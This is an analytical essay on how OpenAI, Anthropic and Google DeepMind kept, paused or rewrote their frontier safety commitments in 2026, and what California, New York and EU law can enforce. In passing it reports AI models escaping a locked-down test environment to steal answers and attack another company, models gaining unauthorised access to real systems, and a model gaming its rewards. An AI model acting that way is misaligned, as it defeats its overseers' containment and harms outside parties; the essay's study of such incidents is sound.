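Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the slowdown a good first step. But he told Nolan the day before the release that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing. Outsiders had little chance to check such doubts before the release, because OpenAI publicly confirmed that Astra was Critical only two days beforehand and published the full system card on release day.

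### Did a partial pause keep the promise?

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". With Astra, it stopped the work that fell short of its new requirements but let other development continue.

The best defence of the partial pause is that OpenAI had to have "specified" the standards before continuing. On August 7 it announced stricter controls and paused whatever didn't comply. If those controls were the Critical standard, OpenAI met the condition for continuing on the day it announced the problem. A full halt would also have stopped the safety tests and alignment training that Astra needed.

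But OpenAI's later statements suggest that it hadn't finished the standards. On August 18 it was still validating its safeguards with smaller runs and rewriting its framework, and it said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing one. On September 1 it wrote that it had held back the larger runs while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment. If OpenAI was still working out what a Critical model required, its promise called for a halt, and some Astra training should have stopped too.

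OpenAI could also argue that the rule didn't apply until it confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, but this would be a poor argument because it would let a company avoid the halt by delaying the finding until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI cited the framework when it restricted Astra on August 7, so it apparently accepted that uncertainty was enough to require action.

On balance, OpenAI followed the purpose of its promise but probably not its exact wording. An exception for safety work would have been sensible, and OpenAI could have written one into the framework beforehand. The looser reading also left it to OpenAI to set the new standard, decide which work met it and choose when to restart the large run.

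Mowshowitz writes that he takes companies' safety documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to act on an obvious danger that its thresholds miss, and to find a way around a threshold when a harmless model crosses it. Mythos fits the first expectation, since Anthropic restricted it when no rule required it to. Working around thresholds is a problem because the company decides which models are harmless.

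### Whether the July model was already Critical

Several experts told Nolan in July that the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack seemed to have already crossed the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the model met the definition. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the definition supported this, because the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws.

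Johnston also gave a reason to doubt that the definition had been met. One way to meet it is to build attacks "of all severity levels" against many critical systems, but it wasn't clear whether the July attack included the most severe kind, such as taking control of the core of an operating system. Also, only five services were known victims.

The attack better fits the other way to qualify, which is to carry out a new strategy against a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The July models were trying to pass a test, and they worked out for themselves that they could escape and steal the answers. OpenAI had locked down their environment to contain them, so by escaping they beat at least one serious defence. OpenAI could still reply that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target, or that the strategy wasn't new.

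OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the classification and said it was conducting a thorough review. It later called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it evidently hadn't put the July model in that category. The experts' argument is stronger on the public facts, though OpenAI has details of the attack that could change that conclusion. If they are right, OpenAI applied the threshold weeks late and should have discovered the danger through testing rather than an attack on another company.

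### The threshold or the incident

The order of events suggests that the Hugging Face attack caused the pause in training. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. In the first week of August, before OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical, a member of its technical staff said at a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". In its September 1 statement, OpenAI also said that the two-week pause took place in the aftermath of the attack.

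The Critical finding then led to restrictions on Astra itself. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of the model's work with tools, paused Astra projects that fell short of the new requirements, and told the government that the release would be late. The hold on the largest run could have come from either cause, and OpenAI did not clearly distinguish between them. It named both as reasons for the slowdown in its August 18 post, but told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini.

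Astra is therefore reasonable evidence that a threshold can delay a release, but weak evidence that a threshold alone can stop training. The delay might have been a few days or several weeks, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure it because the company hadn't announced a release date.

OpenAI also had reasons to slow down that were unrelated to its framework. Several of its safety leaders had recently left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said more researchers would have followed without a pause. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors' desire for new products could push it to move faster, but another attack like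 the one in July could have been disastrous for the sale.

### Anthropic's position that August

Anthropic, by contrast, said in a 186-page risk report published on August 14 that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes.

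The report described Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 62.8 percent on a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory models that it never meant to release, so it wasn't held back in the way Mythos was. Anthropic's staff still used it heavily for coding and other work. The company admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models.

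On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It had looked for such incidents only because of OpenAI's disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute reported another, involving Mythos 5, on August 4. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, that it had responded by suspending some cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

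Given those dates, part of Anthropic's training was probably on hold when the company said no pause was required. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because closing some training environments is different from stopping work on a model. But OpenAI's pause was partial too, and the companies differed less in whether they paused than in what they had disclosed.

Anthropic's August 31 account also describes earlier delays that outsiders could not have counted. In February the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Anthropic attributed these decisions to problems its staff had found,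 and presented none of them as a response to a capability threshold.

Neither company stopped releasing models for long. On September 1, while Astra was still waiting for release, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which improved on coding and other long tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that same day that Astra was Critical and released it two days later. No public document shows that OpenAI moved Astra's date to respond to a rival, though the timing raises that suspicion. OpenAI had restarted its large training run several days before Fable 5.1 appeared.

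## How companies rewrite their thresholds and commitments

A company that doesn't want to follow its safety framework can violate it or rewrite it to allow the same conduct. Rewriting it leaves no violation for critics to point to, but companies also revise their frameworks to fix bad rules.

Anthropic has the fullest public record of revisions, because it publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with notes on what changed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their policies less often, but both have also made their promises depend partly on what rivals do.

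### Nine versions in under three years

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0**, September 2023 | First version | – |
| **2.0**, October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' conduct, new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| **2.1**, March 2025 | New biology threshold, dropped promise to define safety levels in advance | Mixed |
| **2.2**, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
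| **3.0**, February 2026 | Dropped the implied commitment to pause, added Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
| **3.1**, April 2, 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold | Roughly neutral |
| **3.2**, April 29, 2026 | Trustees can demand outside reviews | Stricter |
| **3.3**, May 26, 2026 | Rewritten threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
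| **3.4**, July 8, 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold, fewer staff see full Risk Reports | Mostly looser |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the policy's example of "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic could loosen the restrictions only if AI would be useful for stopping that actor.

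Version 2.0 required much less than an emergency. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. A competitor a few months ahead with weaker security would meet that condition. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

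The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes eleven of the "most notable" changes in version 2.0. The wider exception for rivals isn't among them, although it made every safeguard in the policy conditional.

### The changes before Claude Opus 4

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before training models that needed the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The original promise would have required it to have tests for ASL-4 by then.

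That May, a freelance journalist's article, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. The change was public, but according to a later update to the article, Anthropic's version-history page didn't highlight it, and readers had to open a marked-up PDF to see it.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very skilled employee secretly working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

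Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. In AI research, the main worry was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

This reasoning is plausible, but an employee who stole a model could post it online, where many people could use it without classifiers. Anthropic also cited no new evidence about insiders, and it could have made the same argument a year earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later work on version 3.0, has written that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated employees, and that stopping them was unrealistic in the time available. The amendment adopted the interpretation that Anthropic could meet.

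### What version 3.0 removed

Before February 2026, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that wording and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The ASL-3 safeguards already in place stayed on the first list. Security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state, roughly Level 4 on RAND's scale, moved to the second. Anthropic now writes that it "cannot commit to following" the measures on the second list "unilaterally".

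Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could loosen them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker requirements and strengthens them in certain circumstances:

- If Anthropic has a model that crosses its AI research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
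- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection and delay until it does.
- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The two promises to delay depend on knowing a lot about other companies' unreleased models and undisclosed security measures. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the promises apply. When the evidence is unclear, neither promise requires a delay. Under the old policy, uncertainty about Anthropic's own model was a reason for stronger safeguards.

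Version 3.0 also reduced two AI research thresholds to one. It dropped the lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and kept the one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower threshold. Anthropic no longer promises the written case on misalignment that crossing it would have required, although its new reports may contain much of the same analysis.

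Anthropic also removed references to cyber operations from the policy, without giving a reason. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only something Anthropic was actively assessing. The timing was poor, because six weeks later Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview over its hacking ability.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that stopping is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on every company's models, so a company that stops alone can bear all the disadvantages while removing only part of the danger. If its rivals continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

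Karnofsky's argument is more pessimistic. He doesn't think matching promises would solve the problem, because some companies not far behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would work as a warning. He expects the "zone of ambiguity" between provably low and provably high risk to last, and a company that paused then might look alarmist and help its competitors raise money.

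The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underrate its models. According to Karnofsky, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, because the policy would have required a pause or slowdown. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to protect the models from state hackers by then without stopping, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

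This is an unusually direct account of how a threshold with serious consequences can distort the evidence about whether a model has crossed it. The engineers and managers who make that judgement know that a yes could stop the company's work. A company can reduce this pressure by making the consequences milder. It could instead keep the consequences and have outsiders make the judgement, but Anthropic argues that no established organisations do this kind of review.

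Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since about February 2025, a year before it appeared, which makes it less likely that Anthropic wrote it so that it could release a particular model. He also argued that waiting until a threshold was about to apply would look worse, because other companies would learn that they could drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

### The case against dropping the pause

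Many people had understood the pause as a firm promise, and Anthropic's staff had encouraged them. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, told a critic that the text made the conditions for a pause very clear. After the rewrite, he said he had been describing what the policy stated, not promising that it would never change. That is a fair reading of his words, but a promise to pause isn't worth much if the company can withdraw it before it applies. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes the change as abandoning a commitment not to move ahead if that would be dangerous.

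The collective-action argument also has no obvious limit, because nearly every developer has a less careful rival and could use it at any time. Whether a company is careful depends on what it does, so if Anthropic kept pace with a reckless competitor by dropping the same precautions, its good intentions would do little to make its models safer.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies release would not be. They also think that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

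They became more positive about Anthropic's decision to drop the promise as they compared it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for rivals, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its own models added little to the total risk. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and disclose more. They had never thought a pause very likely, so they believed the company gave up less than it seemed to.

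Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises and leave out the new disclosures. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's, and many of them used it as a model. Karnofsky is less concerned because he doesn't believe any frontier company would have paused for long under such a policy. If he is right, the old promises falsely reassured the public. That is a reason to admit that they did, but also to doubt the new promises.

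### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

In exchange, Anthropic offered two new kinds of disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any unreleased models whose risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. In each report, Anthropic has to estimate how much risk remains after safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes how the policy had changed since the previous report.

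A Risk Report must include a conclusion, whereas a system card can just list test scores. The report must also cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. This requirement is the nearest thing in the policy to an outside veto, but it applies only if Anthropic first admits that the risk across the industry is high.

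An outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers would see nearly everything and could publish their disagreements. Since version 3.2, the trustees can also demand a review at other times, and they must approve the reviewer.

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals and dates that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable". Anthropic can miss them without having to stop anything. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to provide enough pressure, and he thinks a reachable goal motivates people more than an impossible one. Anthropic says its old policy drove the work on classifiers that block biological-weapons requests, a hard goal that proved reachable.

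The early results are encouraging but not very demanding. By April 2, five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic had met a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than finishing them. It completed a more meaningful goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the work of the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result, which is why Williams and Freund say it is "grading its own homework".

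On October 19, Anthropic added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### A threshold that kept moving until Anthropic met it

The AI research threshold has changed more often than any other. Version 3.0 set it at the point where AI could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, companies normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling productivity would probably achieve much less, because researchers would still have to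 wait for experiments.

Under version 3.4, the threshold also wouldn't be met if AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it. Overall progress would look normal, even though AI was responsible for much of it. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch progress that keeps speeding itself up. The reasoning is coherent, but the revision made the threshold harder to reach as Anthropic was getting closer to it.

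On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it declared the threshold met in an amendment to its share prospectus. It based this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. Zinner (2026) quotes the amendment in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and points out that both statements can be true.

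This is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument about pressure. Anthropic made the finding nine months after making it less burdensome to do so, and didn't wait for a model that clearly qualified. But it did so in a document for investors, where hiding a known risk can lead to lawsuits, so the milder policy may not be the only reason.

The finding also shows how much the February rewrite mattered. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to secure a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress against theft by states, or pause. That rule applied to what a model could already do, so a forecast might not have triggered it yet. Under the current policy, the same threshold calls for security research, better records of AI development, alignment tests and stronger red-teaming. Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are demonstrably safe, and neither seems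 likely.

Then, on November 30, Anthropic announced a pause it had not promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. The chief executive disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's own steps as voluntary.

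Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause when nothing requires it to. The announcement shows that a company can drop a commitment to pause and still pause, but not that the commitment was unnecessary, because a written rule is most useful when a company's leaders would rather not stop. A halt to general release also doesn't necessarily stop training or internal use. Still, Anthropic has now done alone part of what it said it couldn't promise to do alone, and its rivals' behaviour over the coming months will be better evidence on the collective-action argument than anyone had in February.

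### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions

Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company scored each risk after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if every score was Medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if every score was High or lower. The April 2025 version replaced the scores with a judgement about whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also dropped persuasion from the main risk categories.

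The same revision added OpenAI's clause on rivals, which the company didn't invoke for GPT-5.3-Codex. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception because it requires a rival to have released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, while Anthropic needed only to believe that a rival was on track to pass a threshold. The other conditions, such as announcing the change, would make the clause hard to use quietly, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

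On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Sixteen days later, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had published the new version of the framework by early December.

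If the new text allows safety tests and alignment training to continue while OpenAI halts other work on a Critical model, it will correct a flaw that the Astra episode exposed. But letting OpenAI decide case by case which work may continue would make the looser reading of 2026 permanent.

Google DeepMind has mostly expanded its Frontier Safety Framework. In February 2025, it recommended a security level for each threshold and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. But the February version also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but didn't specify how far behind they would have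 to be for Google not to adopt its own.

All three companies had therefore made their promises at least partly conditional on what rivals did by April 2025, well before version 3.0. Each clause is reasonable for a company with reckless competitors, but together the clauses let each company cite another's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own, so all three could loosen their rules without breaking a promise.

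### Telling a correction from a retreat

Four questions help distinguish a correction from a retreat. Did the company revise the rule just before it would have applied? Did it give evidence about the danger, or only about the burden of compliance? Did the change make the rule stricter or looser? Could someone with no stake in the next release have blocked the change?

| Revision | Timing | Reason given | Direction | Assessment |
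|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic 2.2**, insiders | Eight days before ASL-3 first applied | An argument about threats, without new evidence | Looser | Looks like a retreat |
| **Anthropic 3.0**, pause | Before the higher thresholds applied | Two years' experience, and rivals | Looser | A retreat on safeguards, openly explained |
| **Anthropic 3.2**, outside review | No known link to a release | Accountability | Stricter | An improvement |
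| **Anthropic 3.4**, AI research | Four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met | A case the old definition handled badly | Looser | Probably a correction |
| **OpenAI**, misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Day of release | Ambiguous wording | Looser | Looks like a retreat |

Timing is the easiest of these to check, but it can mislead because companies learn most about a rule when they first try to apply it. The reason given for a change matters more. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.4 would make sense to someone who didn't know which models the company was building, while OpenAI's clarification was useful mainly for the model it was releasing that day.

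Approval is the weakest part of the record. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees, who can't veto them. The public can at least compare the new text with the old, which isn't possible with the Pentagon's unpublished rewrite of its weapons directive.

To make it harder to weaken their commitments, companies could apply stricter rules at once but looser rules only to models whose training began after the change. Until the looser rules applied, the company would report its results under both versions, so that readers could see whether the revision had changed the outcome. The drawback is that a bad rule would sometimes stay in force for one more model.

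## What laws and agreements between companies can enforce

A company can easily break or rewrite a safety framework that only it can enforce. Three governments have laws that could change this. California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own frameworks since January 2026. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over the most advanced models on August 2, and a New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. But none of these laws requires a company to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, which California's DMV does require for driverless cars.

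### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that requires more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally.

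The company chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and it decides whether to release the model. A framework with very high thresholds and weak safeguards could satisfy the law if it covered every required topic. A company that promises more takes on more legal risk, because the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

With each new frontier model, the company has to publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe what part outsiders played in it. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

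A company may change its framework at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so it could loosen a rule on the day it releases a model and explain the change a month later. The state has no power to reject the justification.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most categories of incident involve a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report it, but only if escaping from a test environment counts as deception.

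Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. They narrowed the definition of some incidents and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier drafts would also have let the Attorney General update key definitions by regulation.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and his office has no routine way to find violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the office will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report violations, and they are probably the most likely source of evidence about a broken promise inside a company.

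### Powerful models below the computing threshold

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already miss important models. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 does, California doesn't treat those models as frontier models or require the company to publish a risk summary when it releases them. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less willing company could stop.

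The gap will grow as training methods improve. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's RSP. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about a ninth as many in two years:

10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

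### How New York removed its gate

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required a yearly audit by an outside firm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended law, which she signed on March 27, 2026, has neither the release gate nor the audit requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

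The ban would have been hard to apply because New York had not defined "unreasonable" any more precisely than California's DMV has for cars. But it would have given the state grounds to challenge a release even if the company had followed its own framework.

Most of what remains copies SB 53, but a few parts are stricter. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models.

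CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the country: the strictest state proposals failed, and the laws that passed resembled what companies were already doing.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. Companies that offer models above it in the EU must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm from those models, unless the Commission's AI Office exempts them. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not, according to Tech Policy Press. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

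Signatories still write their own frameworks, but the Code sets some minimum standards. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, describe several:

- Independent outsiders must evaluate each new model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed.
- Evaluators need adequate time before release, and the Code recommends at least 20 business days. The US government's testers had one week with Claude Opus 4.6.
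- A company's security has to cover threats from insiders, so a signatory can't drop them altogether by amending its own policy.
- The company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Until August 2026, the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can now compel them. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and seek fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Of the powers in these laws, this is the closest to California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits. But it works as a demotion rather than a gate, because a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model.

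The enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. They have to oversee companies that can each release several models in a few months.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the thresholds** | The company | The company | The company, within the Code's minimum standards |
| **Outside evaluation** | Company must disclose how far it used any | Same | Expected for most new models |
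| **Time to report a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of global turnover |
| **Power to stop an unsafe model** | None in the penalty clause | None since the amendment | The Commission can restrict market access |

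### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, although it could have submitted its RSP as the framework the law requires. Anthropic said the new document would serve SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". California can therefore fine Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework but not simply for breaking the RSP.

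Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The state can't directly enforce the RSP's more specific commitments, such as delaying a model if Anthropic has a clear lead.

The split between the RSP and Anthropic's legal framework made little difference to the company's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026. Even if the RSP had been the legal framework, SB 53 would have required only a published justification, which Anthropic gave anyway. The split matters more if Anthropic breaks a promise that is still in the RSP. The state might still have a case if the company had misled the public, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

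The legal document is broader in one respect, because it treats cyberattacks as a risk category and the RSP did not when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. If every ambitious promise became legally binding, they would make fewer of them, and a voluntary policy lets them try rules that might not work. But SB 53's supporters hoped to turn the industry's existing promises into legal duties, and a company can avoid many of those duties by writing a second, vaguer set of promises.

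### Fines compared with the cost of waiting

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That is about $75,000 a minute, so a company of this size earns SB 53's maximum fine in about 13 minutes:

$1,000,000 / $75,000 ≈ 13

A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in the amount of New York's $3 million penalty in about 40 minutes. The EU's penalty of 3 percent of yearly turnover equals about 11 days of revenue (0.03 × 365), or $1.2 billion for the same company.

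A company choosing between a fine and a delay would compare the fine with the sales it would lose by waiting. It would lose only part of its revenue, because customers would keep paying for its older models. But a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue takes in about $760 million a week. If a delay reduced that by just 1 percent, the company would lose $7.6 million a week, more than seven times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

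The European fine is large enough to change a company's decision about whether to delay. If the company lost 5 percent of its revenue during a delay, it would take about 31 weeks to lose as much as the maximum fine. But with a 10 percent chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine would equal the losses from only about three weeks of delay.

These figures leave out some costs of breaking the law. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might find several in one release. A public finding could also frighten customers, or investors in a company about to sell shares. Still, a penalty that doesn't grow with revenue weakens as the company grows. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that federal penalties scale with global revenue and rise for repeated violations.

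### Enforcement so far

California has not announced any penalty under SB 53, including over the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The state sued OpenAI in November under older laws and is seeking an injunction, a court order that can require a company to change its conduct. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

Two days before its powers began, the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September it had formally asked several unnamed developers for information about security, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

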